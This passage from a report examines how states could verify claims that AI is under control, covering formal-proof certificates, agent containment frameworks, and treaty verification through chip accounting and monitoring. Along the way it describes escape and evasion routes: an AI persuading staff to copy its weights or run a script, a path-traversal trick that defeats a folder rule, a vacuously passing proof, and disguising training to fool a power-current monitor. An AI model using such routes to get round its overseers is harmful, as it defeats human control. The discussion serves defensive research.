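If *ε* is one in a million, the guarantee is 99.9% over 1,000 steps but only 37% over a million. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving a system for a limited period, after which it shuts down or enters a safe mode unless it passes verification again. This helps if people use the pauses to correct the world model. If they renew a 1,000-step approval 1,000 times without correcting the model, the guarantee over the whole run falls to the same 37%.

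### Screening DNA orders

One of the paper's examples is a machine that makes DNA to order. A customer might order a sequence that helps to build a dangerous virus, so an AI screens the orders. The specification requires the AI to reject sequences that someone could use to make pathogens or toxic substances, and to accept useful ones. The world model describes how molecular structure relates to disease. For each sequence, the verifier has to show that the risk of harmful use is below a conservative limit.

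Suppose the limit is one in a million per order and the company fills 10,000 orders a year. If the world model is right, the chance of making at least one harmful sequence that year is at most 10,000 × 0.000001, or 1%. Suppose biologists also estimate that the model misses a danger in at most one in a million approved orders. That adds at most another 1%, so the company can claim at least a 98% chance of a year without a harmful order. A proof supports the first 1%, but the second depends on the biologists' judgement, and a better verifier would not reduce it.

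Proving that the machine never makes a sequence on a fixed list would be much easier. This needs no model of biology, and Dalrymple and colleagues count provable limits of this kind among the "low-hanging fruit". But it offers no protection against dangerous sequences that are not on the list.

To support a claim of control, the world model would have to cover people and computer networks, which are harder to predict than a DNA machine. Dalrymple and colleagues answer the objection that the world is too complex to model by arguing that an AI able to carry out an elaborate plan to escape control would need to predict the world well, so good enough models must be possible. They may be right, but a model that exists only inside a neural network is of little use to an auditor, and they concede that it may be impossible for a model of human behaviour to be both accurate and interpretable.

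They suggest that the world model can allow each person a range of behaviour instead of predicting what the person will do. The proof then has to hold whatever the person does. For example, an AI might talk an employee into copying its weights. The model would let the employee do anything that the building and the computer permissions allow, so the proof would hold however persuasive the AI was. But the proof would be possible only if no employee could take the weights out. The method replaces a question about persuasion with one about locks and permissions, which engineers are better able to answer.

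### A running estimate of harm

When nobody can write a single trustworthy world model, the verifier can work with many at once. Dalrymple and colleagues sketch this approach and credit Bengio with a fuller account. The system keeps a set of theories about the world and weights each by how well it fits the data. Before the AI acts, it estimates the chance of harm:

> P(harm | action, data) = sum over all theories of P(theory | data) × P(harm | action, theory)

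Suppose three theories have weights of 90%, 9% and 1%, and the chance that an action does harm under them is 0.1%, 1% and 50% respectively. The weighted average is 0.68%, so a gatekeeper with a limit of 1% would let the action through. Most of that 0.68% comes from the least likely theory. If that theory is true, the real risk is 50%, so the average is not an upper bound on the risk. A more cautious gatekeeper could use the highest risk under any theory with a weight of at least 1%, and would block the action.

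The cautious figure is a true upper bound only if the set includes the correct theory, or one that predicts harm equally well, and that theory has kept enough weight. If a theory starts with zero weight, no amount of data can raise it. The theories also need a usable definition of harm. The exact calculation is usually far too large to carry out, so a neural network has to estimate the weights. Dalrymple and colleagues expect the estimate to approach the right answer as the network grows and trains for longer, but it could still be too low at any point. A guarantee that holds only in the limit is level 6 on their verifier scale, two levels below what they ask for.

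The result is a degree of belief about one action, given certain data and starting weights. Two governments with different starting weights could get different numbers from the same data without either making a mistake. A rival also couldn't check the number line by line, as it could a proof. It would have to trust the network that estimated the weights or repeat the work.

### Why a rival might accept a certificate

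A rival state can run its own checker on an ordinary proof, so it doesn't have to trust whoever produced the proof, even if that was an AI trying to deceive everyone. If the checker is only a few hundred lines long, the state could have several teams write separate versions and compare the results. With a test report, it has to trust that someone ran the tests honestly and didn't leave out the bad results.

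Supporters of this view have written little about states. Dalrymple and colleagues give the subject one paragraph, saying that certificates could help parties coordinate with "minimal trust". They compare this with nuclear treaties, several of which countries could ratify largely because each side could check that the other's nuclear activities weren't serving military ends. They don't say what two governments should ask each other to prove. The comparison also makes certificates seem somewhat more capable than they are, since nuclear inspectors visit sites and measure material, which no certificate can do. Tegmark and Omohundro's global standard would bind companies everywhere, but they model it on drug regulation, in which a company answers to its own government.

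More recently, in *Safeguarded AI*, Nora Ammann, who directs the British research programme of that name, has described what is missing. She writes that an outside party needs "good reason to trust that the proof actually pertains to the system in question", and that some parties will also need to keep their code private. She points to zero-knowledge proofs, which let one side show that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it, but says that adapting them to this scale needs more work. Critics doubt that a proof can ever be shown to match a running system this closely.

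### The British programme changes course

The programme is the largest test of these ideas described so far in this report. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, has backed it with £59 million. It began in mid-2024 under David Dalrymple, the framework's lead author, and will end in late 2027. Ammann writes that the original aim was to show that frontier AI could do valuable work in critical industries under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only behind verifiable gatekeepers.

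The first applications were narrow. According to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025), nine teams received funding, two of them led from Oxford. One Oxford team set out to verify AI that manages business processes. The other is working on AI that coordinates electric cars, heat pumps and batteries on the British power grid. Grid operators have so far avoided such AI because it lacks safety guarantees.

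In November 2025 the programme dropped its plan to fund a team dedicated to developing specialised AI. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he would probably have picked none of the applicants, because he expected ordinary frontier models to gain many of the needed abilities anyway. The £18 million set aside for the team went to tools for modelling and proof. ARIA then cancelled a second round of projects on physical systems such as power grids and turned to cybersecurity.

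ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* gives a reason for that second change that bears directly on control claims. The programme had wanted to demonstrate a much safer way to deploy AI than general-purpose chat, but rapid progress had since disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. A gatekeeper can't protect anyone from a model that people can download and run without it.

Ammann took over from Dalrymple in 2026, and in May she wrote that "timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow has become less likely". The programme would instead work on making society more resilient. Dalrymple had already told The Guardian that a complete guarantee of reliability might not arrive in time, according to Storyboard18's *World running out of time for AI safety* (2026). A control claim needs other states to accept the method, and the programme no longer counts on that happening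 soon, though neither Ammann nor Dalrymple reports that the mathematics failed.

ARIA now funds eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million. Their aims range from containing AI agents to protecting the code on Android devices. The precedent is an American military research programme in which verified components, including seL4, withstood sustained attack by hired testers on real systems, one of them a manned helicopter.

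The demonstrations so far concern helicopter software, a messaging app, power grids and business processes, which are all narrow domains. In Tegmark's results, general-purpose AI writes the proofs, but the theorems are about the programs it writes, not about the AI itself. Of the projects ARIA mentions, the one on containing AI agents comes closest to addressing loss of control, but containment depends largely on the ordinary software around an agent.

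## The view that proofs should guard the boundary

Other researchers limit their proofs to that ordinary software and the hardware through which the AI acts. They don't try to prove anything about the AI itself, and they claim no more than their proofs support. They therefore don't need a world model of biology or human behaviour, or a definition of harm. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) places the burden of verification on "the small mechanism, not the open-ended generator".

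Royce Moon of the company Enclave Intelligence and Lav Varshney of Stony Brook University worked this view out in detail in *Containment Verification* (2026). They compare their method to the control rods of a nuclear reactor, which drop under gravity when operators lose active control, whatever has gone wrong in the reactor.

### A model that may ask for anything

The containment layer of an AI agent is usually a program called a framework. It accepts only certain kinds of request from the model, such as "read this file", each with defined fields. Programmers call this set of possible requests a type.

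In their proof, Moon and Varshney replace the model with an empty procedure. The proof assumes only that this procedure returns some request of the right type, so the verifier has to prove the safety property for every possible sequence of requests. This is like proving that an enemy at a control panel can't do damage with any sequence of button presses.

The proof also stays valid when the model is retrained, until someone changes the framework. This removes one of the obstacles to using a theorem to support a claim of control, at least for updates to the model.

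The safety policy is a condition on a single step:

> Π(*s*, *a*, *e*, *s′*)

Here *s* is the state of the framework before the step, *a* is the action the model requests, *e* is the event the framework sends to the outside world, such as opening a file, and *s′* is the state after the step. If the framework refuses a request, *e* is an event with no effect. The policy can therefore restrict what the framework does, not just what it logs.

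A policy of this form can't require the model to be truthful, because that would mean interpreting its words. Moon and Varshney leave truthfulness, deception and manipulation to other methods.

### An agent with three rules

Suppose a company uses an agent to prepare its monthly sales report. The agent may read files only in the folder /sales, may call only a calculator and a chart tool, and may take at most *N* = 100 steps. It has two kinds of action, *read(p)* for a file path *p* and *call(t, x)* for a tool *t* with input *x*. If *k* is the number of steps so far, the policy is:

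> If *e* opens the file *p*, then *p* is in /sales.
>
> If *e* calls the tool *t*, then *t* is on the list.
>
> After the step, *k* ≤ *N*.

The framework adds one to *k* for every request, including those it refuses, and shuts the agent down after the hundredth. It checks the path before opening any file and the list before calling any tool.

The proof has two cases, because every request is either a *read* or a *call*. In each case the framework has made the relevant check before anything happens, so the first two conditions hold. The count starts at zero and can't pass 100, so the third holds too. The argument works the same way as the one for the spending limit.

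### From a simple description to real code

Real frameworks are more complicated than this description. Moon and Varshney therefore use two models, an abstract one that is easy to reason about and a detailed one that follows the program's operation more closely. They prove that the detailed model refines the abstract one, meaning that each step of the detailed model matches a step the abstract model allows.

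Suppose the sales agent's framework keeps no counter but writes one log entry for every request. The two models match when *k* equals the number of log entries. A refinement proof has to establish three things:

1. The starting states match. Here *k* is zero and the log is empty.
2. Whenever the detailed model takes a step from a matching state, the abstract model can respond to the same action with a corresponding event, and the new states match. Here both *k* and the length of the log go up by one.
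3. If the abstract step obeys the abstract policy, the detailed step obeys the policy for the detailed model.

Suppose a programmer forgets to log refused requests. After a refusal, *k* rises but the log stays the same length, so the second condition fails and the verifier rejects the proof. If the mistake went undetected, the agent could keep making forbidden requests without ever reaching its limit.

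The theorem assumes that the abstract model obeys its policy at every step, for every possible sequence of actions, and that the detailed model refines the abstract one. It follows that the detailed model obeys its own policy at every step, no matter what chooses the actions.

To see why, take any run of the detailed model, which starts in a state that matches the abstract starting state. The second refinement condition gives each action in turn a matching abstract step, so there is an abstract run with exactly the same actions. That abstract run obeys the policy throughout by the first assumption, so the detailed run does too by the third refinement condition.

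A machine can check both assumptions for a particular framework. But applying the theorem to a deployed system requires a further condition, which Moon and Varshney call effect exclusivity. Every effect that the agent can have on the outside world must pass through the verified interface and correspond to an event in the model. If the sales agent could also run its own Python code, it could open the private payroll file directly, even though the theorem would still be true of the model.

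The proof also doesn't cover the operating system or the hardware. Moon and Varshney recommend isolating the agent by other means too, but this isolation can also fail. In 2026, for example, researchers disclosed Copy Fail, a flaw that had been in the Linux kernel for nearly a decade.

The remaining trusted base includes the policy, the rules for matching the two models, the proof tools and a small piece of code that passes the model's requests to the framework. It excludes the AI model, its training and its prompts, which are the parts researchers understand least.

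### The PocketFlow test

Moon and Varshney tested the method on PocketFlow, a deliberately small open-source framework. Their version had four types of action, and its policy had the same three parts as the sales agent's.

Writing specifications and proofs by hand has usually made such work expensive, so they had language models write them in Dafny. One danger was that a model would look at the code and write a specification that merely described it, faults included. To prevent this, they hid the code from the model while it wrote the safety property. They also required each result to pass three automatic checks:

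- The file had to be well formed.
- A version of the proof with its substance removed had to fail.
- A version with a plausible error planted in it had to fail.

Moon and Varshney used two agent programs, one that read files and one that looked up documents before answering questions. They ran each program twice, once with the code hidden and once with it visible. Dafny accepted every final proof, taking 1.2 to 2.5 seconds for each path through a program. Unlike the time a neural network verifier needs, this time doesn't depend on the size of the AI model. They then compiled the verified code to Python and sent it a mixture of permitted and forbidden requests, and the code recorded only permitted events.

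In one run, though, a proof succeeded for the wrong reason. The document program kept a list of the documents it had read and checked each against a list of allowed ones. The template for specifications had places for files, tools and steps, but none for documents. When the code was hidden, the language model treated each document as a tool call, so the proof still restricted the documents. When the code was visible, the model distinguished documents from tools and left the record of tool calls empty. The proof had to show that every recorded tool call was on the allowed list. This was true because there were no recorded tool calls, so the proof did not restrict the documents.

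The proof was valid and passed all three checks, but it put no limit on which documents the agent could read. Moon and Varshney propose also checking that each such record can contain something. This check would catch the error, so the gap is technical.

The file rule has a similar weakness. The condition in the published proof requires only that each recorded path *starts with* the name of the permitted folder. For the sales agent, the path /sales/../payroll/salaries.csv would meet that condition. But in most operating systems ".." means "go up one level", so the path leads out of /sales and into the payroll folder. Unless other code deals with such paths first, the agent could read everyone's salary without breaking the rule. This trick is decades old, and programmers know how to block it, but a reader who saw only a summary such as "the agent reads files only in its own folder" would have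 no reason to look for it.

### Adding an email tool

The company now wants the sales agent to send its report, and adds an email tool to the list. The input *x* to this tool is an address and a message. None of the three conditions involves *x*, so the theorem still holds with the same proof.

The agent can now send up to 100 emails to anyone and include anything it has read in /sales. It could also write to an administrator, claim that the reporting system has broken down and ask him to run a short script. If he does, the script can do things that the framework would have refused, even though the agent took only permitted actions.

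Whether this breaks effect exclusivity depends on what counts as an effect of the agent. If the administrator's actions count, the condition fails for almost any system whose output people read, because even the sales report could persuade someone to do something. If they don't count, the theorem applies, but it doesn't rule out one of the main ways a clever AI might escape. This gap is conceptual, because more computing power wouldn't settle which reading is right.

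A company can still make the email tool much narrower. Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026), in *Agenra*, describe a permission checker with a core that they verified in Lean. In their example, an agent has to send the public part of a private report to Alice, and send it only once. The checker allows the email if three conditions hold:

- The text came from a function that selects approved fields.
- The address came from a designated directory.
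- The agent hasn't yet used its one attempt.

The checker deducts the attempt before the mail tool runs, so the agent can't try again even if the email fails.

Getting these rules right took several steps. An earlier policy had no rule about where the text came from, so the agent could send Alice any text classed as public. Shivakumar and colleagues added one, but the agent could still pass an attacker's text through the approved function and send her the result. They stopped that with another rule, about where the function got its input.

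Some of the system remains unproved, including the Python code that translates requests for the verified core. The company also has to trust that the function removes confidential fields and that the directory is correct. If someone tampers with the directory, the checker will approve the wrong address.

With all these rules in place, the agent can do almost nothing with the email tool except send Alice the approved report. This gives it little opportunity to manipulate her, but also prevents it from answering her questions about the figures.

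### Why interfaces widen

Moon and Varshney acknowledge that their guarantee gets weaker as the interface gets wider. If the interface includes a shell, a tool that runs whatever command the agent types, the proof may show little beyond the fact that the agent runs commands. They write that "an agent that cannot issue an action cannot succeed at it", but this also applies to actions that its owner would find useful.

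Suppose a company lets its customer service agent choose among 20 approved messages. An employee can read all of them in a few minutes. If the agent may instead write its own 50-character messages, using only 26 letters and a space, there are more than 10⁷¹ possibilities. Nobody can read them all, and nobody has a formal rule that separates the manipulative ones from the rest. But a customer with an unusual question may need an answer that isn't among the 20, and a competitor's agent may be able to give it.

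Widening permissions can also have unintended effects. Shivakumar and colleagues give the example of an agent that may delete object B once and object A once. The framework checks the permissions in that order and uses the first one that fits. If someone widens the first permission to cover either object and the agent deletes A first, it uses up the wider permission and can no longer delete B, which was part of its intended task. It can, however, delete A a second time, which the original permissions forbade.

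Their tool can check whether a change of permissions keeps existing tasks working. They wrote 51 test changes, and the tool certified exactly the 21 that kept those tasks working. But a change can preserve every task and still be unsafe. When they raised the limit on emails to Alice, every existing task still worked, but the agent could now send her a second email.

AI agents' tools are becoming more powerful. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) studied 177,436 public tools for AI agents created between November 2024 and February 2026. Tools that change something, for example by editing files or sending emails, rose from 27% to 65% of downloads. General-purpose tools, such as those that let an agent control a web browser or run any code, rose from 41% to 50%. Downloads don't show how often agents used the tools, and the data leave out companies' private tools. Still, the figures suggest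 that many developers want the kind of interface for which a boundary proof guarantees the least.

One response is to check a command's effects instead of its appearance. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that runs each shell command in a disposable copy of the system before letting its effects reach the real one. The monitor sometimes blocks harmless work and can't catch attacks that depend on the meaning of what the agent writes.

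### Omohundro's narrower aim

Omohundro, who with Tegmark had called proof the only path to controllable AGI, later described an aim much closer to the boundary view. Replying to critics online in 2024, he wrote that he was focused on making infrastructure safe against attacks by AI. He wanted software without security holes, cryptography that an AI can't break and hardware that doesn't leak signals. He accepted that the behaviour of intelligent systems would be hard to predict in detail, but thought engineers could still prove that it would stay within set limits.

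For DNA synthesis, Omohundro suggested a machine that makes only sequences with a digital signature from a regulator, rather than a verifier that judges each order. The machine would erase its cryptographic keys if it detected tampering. Engineers would need to prove only that it checks signatures correctly. The regulator would still have to judge which sequences are safe.

One critic objected that a hostile AI could avoid protected infrastructure by building its own in a hidden place. Omohundro agreed that this could be a huge problem. In the end state he had in mind, all AIs would have to run on a single proven infrastructure, and he thought the period before then would be the most dangerous.

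He also suggested that provable hardware might help countries look for hidden AI. They could install networks of sensors that provably transmit nothing unless they detect a specified situation. A government might accept such a sensor in places where it would never allow a foreign camera. Omohundro thought this could make treaties against hidden AI possible, though he said he didn't yet understand the dynamics very well.

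Suppose a sensor in a data centre should raise an alarm only when power use exceeds an agreed level. The host country wants a proof that the sensor sends nothing else, and the other country wants a proof that the alarm always goes off when it should. But if the sensor normally sends nothing, silence could mean either that power use is low or that the host has cut the cable. A signed "all clear" every hour would let the other country detect a cut cable, but it would also reveal slightly more about the site. Both theorems would concern a simple device, so they would be far easier to prove than anything about the AI in the building. However, they wouldn't show whether the AI is under control, because the sensor measures only power use.

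### The claim between states

A state that adopted the boundary view could make this claim to a rival:

> This system cannot perform these actions through this interface.

For example, a state might prove that an agent in its weather service can't connect to any address outside a list of 12, can't read the files that contain its own weights and can't start a copy of itself. The state could let a rival check the proof without revealing the weights, and it could retrain the agent without proving everything again. The two governments also wouldn't have to agree on what human control means.

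Several actions that could lead to active loss of control fit this form. Moon and Varshney list copying the model's weights to an outside address, interfering with monitoring and making unauthorised network connections. Passive loss of control doesn't fit, because an agent whose advice officials always approve may never make a forbidden request.

The claim is also weaker when an agent can contact other people's computers. As another of Omohundro's critics pointed out, proving that a program is secure is very different from proving that it is no threat to anything else. An agent might send a foreign power company a series of requests that each look normal but together trigger a flaw nobody knew about. To rule this out, the prover would need an exact description of the power company's systems, which a rival is unlikely to provide. It would be much easier to prove that the agent can't contact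 the company at all, but then the agent couldn't do any useful work that requires contact.

The proof is therefore likely to be strongest for the systems that worry a rival least. A weather agent can manage with a short list of actions. An agent that writes software or looks for security flaws needs to run code, and a state that removed this ability would put itself at a disadvantage unless its rival did the same. Two states could reduce that disadvantage by agreeing to the same limits, such as a rule that no agent able to run arbitrary commands may access its own weights. If either state later added a tool to a certified interface, the new certificate would have to list it. The rival would still need to understand what the tool allows, because a single entry such as "web browser" gives the agent access to much of the internet.

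## The view that states should verify inputs and conduct instead

A rival state that accepted the weather agent's certificate would learn nothing about a neighbouring data centre. Researchers who study treaty verification therefore tend to start by asking how many AI chips a state has, what it runs on them, how large a model it trains and what the people involved are willing to report. Much of this checking would not require understanding how a model works.

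The case for this approach rests mainly on specialised chips, because frontier AI needs thousands of them and very few companies can make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Chips are also harder to hide than algorithms, which anyone can copy in secret, because they have to come from factories that inspectors can watch and they take up space and power for as long as they run. Inspectors can also count them, so if they know the total and can account for 95% of it, at most 5% remains for anything else.

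Under this approach, inspectors who can't tell what a chip is doing can still insist that its owner switch it off. A draft treaty published by If Anyone Builds It, the website of a 2025 book on superintelligence, requires such chips to be switched off and has inspectors keep checking that they stay off.

### Where a certificate fits

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, divide the task into four subgoals. They consider only large-scale AI, by which they mean work that occupies thousands of high-end chips for several months. Each state declares its large clusters and what it runs on them. The other side then tries to verify that:

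- **1.A:** the declared models and outputs came about as the state claims;
- **1.B:** they have the properties that the rules require;
- **2.A:** the state's known data centres do no large-scale work that it failed to declare;
- **2.B:** it has no hidden data centres, or scattered collections of chips, large enough for a violation.

If all four hold, every large-scale use of AI in that state complies, because nothing else is left.

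A proof certificate helps only with 1.B. Suppose a state proves that the software around its most powerful model never opens a connection to an unlisted address, and a rival accepts the proof. The rival still needs 1.A to know that the proof applies to the model the state actually uses. It needs 2.A to know that the same building isn't running a second model without the software, and 2.B to rule out another building. Baker and colleagues similarly argue that a verifier could have a perfect set of evaluations and still not know about hidden models it should test.

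Cryptographers have proposed proofs of training, which would help with 1.A by showing that a training run took place as declared. These proofs would not establish how the trained model will behave.

A state that wants to cheat will do so where it is least likely to be caught. Baker and colleagues conclude that the overall chance of detecting a violation is therefore roughly the chance at the weakest subgoal. Suppose inspectors would catch 95% of violations under 1.A, 80% under 1.B, 90% under 2.A and 40% under 2.B. The state would choose to violate 2.B by building a hidden data centre, and would have a 60% chance of escaping detection. A flawless proof could raise the detection rate under 1.B to 100%, but the state's chance of escaping detection under 2.B would still be 60%.

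### Six layers of checking

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification. Each should cover all four subgoals on its own, so that a state that defeated one would still face the others.

| Layer | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips run only approved system software and log traces of their work | Untrusted suppliers; some existing chips may need replacing |
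| Network taps | Jointly vetted devices read the traffic between chips and compare it with the declarations | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware next to the chips |
| Analogue sensors | Sensors measure power use, while trusted chips rerun samples of the declared work | Probably needs separate trusted clusters |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
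| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Accomplices may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, hacking and intercepted signals | Third parties find the results hard to verify |

States could start on the last three fairly soon, but nobody knows how well they would work. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the first three until researchers make substantial progress. Ordinary inspection can fill some of the gap. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates inspection as deployable now, though it takes a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring.

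Later work has begun to build the technical layers. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record the data that enters and leaves a cluster, as evidence for 1.A and 2.A. It does not cover hidden data centres.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped an analogue current probe to the power supply of one NVIDIA H200 and recorded the current during the operator's declared work, which was running a small language model and sitting idle. Software learned the patterns in those recordings and flagged anything different, so it needed no examples of cheating. Kimpson then hid training by alternating it with the declared work. The software caught all 188 episodes he scored, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

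The weak point was the reference recording, which inspectors have to make on the operator's own chip. Part of the recording sets the alarm threshold. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes in that part, the monitor missed all of one run in which training shared the chip with declared work. It didn't raise more false alarms, so inspectors would have had no hint that anything was wrong. Testing the monitor with undisguised training wouldn't have revealed the problem either, because it still flagged more than 99% of that.

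The experiment used a model with 168 million parameters and an operator who didn't adapt his disguise to the detector. A government with 100,000 chips could put much more effort into evading detection.

### Why the Oxford report looks upstream

Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report from 2025, ask which agreements states could actually check. They give these rough answers:

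| Example of an agreement | Verifiable today | After five years of serious work |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Share AI chips | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Pool resources for a common goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to AI emergencies in computer systems | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computation in data centres | No | Yes |
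| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

The political limits in the first two rows arise because the sender must accept the risk that the recipient will misuse what it gets. Regulating data centres is harder because a state must show what its chips are computing without giving away its secrets. One proposed solution is a neutral data centre that both sides build and guard. It would run agreed tests on a state's models and release only the results. Weapons would still be difficult to verify because they move around and armies are reluctant to reveal how they work.

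Harack and colleagues make these forecasts even though they assume that algorithms may improve quickly and that developers can split a training run among many small data centres, both of which would make verification harder.

Harack and colleagues prefer rules about how states make models to rules about how states use them. They compare this to an agreement about coal and steel instead of tanks, and argue that agreements on the "roots" of power are more stable. One plausible reason is that a country that breaks a limit on steel still has to build the tanks, which gives its neighbours time to respond. They add that nobody yet knows how powerful AI will become or how it will affect the military balance. A limit on production would still work in more of the possible futures than a limit on one use.

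### A training limit in place of a safety test

Ideally, a treaty would restrict AI systems according to how dangerous they are. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest that developers might need international approval of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough. They set the idea aside because the field understands AI safety too poorly, and instead use the amount of computation in training as a proxy for danger. They also warn that the science of evaluating finished models is so immature that inspectors may be unable to verify many important properties, even with secure access to the right model.

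They wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe. A year later, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty, to be led by the United States and China, that would limit computation. They would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it, so they use computation as "an available proxy".

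The draft counts floating-point operations, the individual calculations that chips perform during training:

| Operations in a training run | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² | No report or approval |
| Above 10²² | The developer reports the code, data and planned computation in advance; American and Chinese inspectors on site must both approve |
| Above 10²³, for post-training | Banned |
| Above 10²⁴, for any training | Banned |

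Post-training means further training of a model after its first, general training. The draft also counts as post-training any training of a model that existed before the treaty, so developers can't get round the ban by building on an old model. Approved runs may use only methods on an agreed list, and the treaty's technical body can pause a run if it sees something worrying.

The ban would stop frontier development. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, three times the limit. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, from May 2026, keeps the same thresholds and notes that about 30 models had passed 10²⁵ by 2025. Under the treaty, a state would no longer need to show rivals that a new and more powerful AI is under control, because it would have agreed not to train one. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for the treaty doesn't exist yet.

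To make the limits enforceable, states would move every cluster with more computing power than 16 NVIDIA H100 chips into declared facilities. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. The draft estimates that they would need about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴.

### Chips that nobody has declared

A state can show that it has an AI capability by demonstrating it. Showing that it lacks one is much harder, and so is showing that no team in the country is doing a certain kind of work. Harack and colleagues call this an asymmetric burden of proof. It applies equally to a claim that an AI is under control and to a promise that nobody has trained anything above a limit.

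They describe three ways of coping with it. Inspectors can concentrate on declared sites, where they can check a state's specific claims. Intelligence agencies can look for omissions, which also deters states from making them. And because the supply of chips is finite, inspectors can limit what a hidden project can do by accounting for more of them.

The last method needs a very accurate count of chips. Suppose a country has a million H100s and inspectors account for 99% of them. If the remaining 10,000 ran at the speed that Scher and colleagues assume for the 16-chip cluster, they could complete a banned training run of 10²⁴ operations in about 28 hours.

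Public knowledge is far below 99%. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner, but had located the facilities for only 15%. Epoch AI used public sources and looked only for large sites, so governments could do better.

States would still have trouble finding small sites. Satellites reliably detect data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. The draft treaty's cut-off is about 600 times lower than that. Scher and colleagues are unsure whether intelligence services could find a site with 1,000 chips, and expect that finding one with fewer than 100 would be quite difficult. Some hiding places have hardly been studied. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) notes that nobody had seriously investigated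 whether underwater centres could be detected.

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for agreements and found that they focus mostly on chips already being monitored. They argue that as violations come to require fewer chips, the search for hidden chips will fail first. If new chips were tracked from the factory, inspectors would have to search only for chips that existed when the treaty began. Undeclared systems are still a weak point for this view too, but it does offer ways to look for them.

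### What the limits stand for

The number of operations needed to train a model to a given level of capability has fallen by a factor of three each year, according to the estimate that Scher and colleagues use. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take about 1.2 × 10²² in four years and less than 10²² a few months later. Anyone with 16 chips could then train it in a week, without reporting the run or registering the chips. Sudden advances could shorten that time. The transformer alone cut the required computation by a factor of about seven.

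Scher and colleagues respond by proposing to restrict research as well. Their treaty would ban or control work on methods that make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this work, so states could check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. But states would again have to prove a negative, and this one is harder to prove because a new algorithm is much easier to hide than a data centre. Baker and colleagues doubt that any agreement could prevent violations indefinitely. They would use verification to monitor the newest capabilities while countries prepare defences against them.

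A training limit also leaves existing models in use. The agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on models that OpenAI had already trained. Two states could keep every new training run below 10²⁴ for years and still lose control of an older system, or gradually hand decisions over to it. Scher and colleagues focus on training partly because controls on the use of models would be more invasive.

Computation is therefore a proxy, just as an output bound or a list of forbidden actions is, and Baker and colleagues say so. Even if a verifier could establish that a model took fewer than a certain number of operations, someone would still need to show separately that the rule serves its purpose, a problem they leave to others.

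A formal proof leaves the same conceptual gap. With a training limit, a state has to argue that models below the limit are too weak to escape. It can revise that argument with experience, since the draft treaty's technical body can test new models and lower the thresholds. But those tests are the immature evaluations that Scher and Thiergart warned about, and they could miss a dangerous change.

Certificates and training limits could also work together. A treaty might allow a training run above 10²⁴ if the finished model operates only behind a certified containment layer, in a data centre that inspectors monitor. The certificate would supply what 1.B requires, and the inspectors would have to verify that the chips are running the certified software.

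## Whether a proof about a model holds for the running system

Even if inspectors confirm that a data centre's chips run the certified software, the certificate contains only a theorem about a mathematical description, while the rival state is worried about the machines and what they do in the world. Computer scientists and philosophers have argued for decades about how much a proof about the description shows about the machines. One early contribution concerned accidental nuclear war.

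### The moon over Greenland

On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule, in Greenland, reported a large Soviet missile attack on the United States. The people who met to assess the threat doubted it because international tension was fairly low, the system was new, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. The radar had picked up its own signals bouncing off the rising moon, which the designers hadn't allowed for.

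In *The Limits of Correctness* (1985), Brian Cantwell Smith argues that proving such a program correct would not have prevented the alarm. Smith, who worked at Xerox, wrote when engineers were proposing systems that would decide within seconds whether to launch missiles.

Smith starts from the fact that programmers always work from a model, which keeps some features of the world and ignores the rest. The model behind many traffic lights represents a vehicle as a quantity of metal above a detector in the road, so a cyclist can wait a long time for a green light. Programmers write both the program and its specification in the model's terms, and a correctness proof compares the two. Smith thinks computer scientists should call the result "relative consistency", because the proof does not address how well the model fits the world. A verified program at Thule could have raised the same alarm,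 because its model did not include the moon.

The specification can also differ from what its authors want. Smith imagines a program that should split a number *C* into factors, with this specification:

> Given *C*, produce *A* and *B* such that *A × B = C*.

Given 14, the program answers 1 and 14, which meets the specification but is useless. When the programmer adds the condition that neither factor may be 1, the program answers −1 and −14, which has the same problem.

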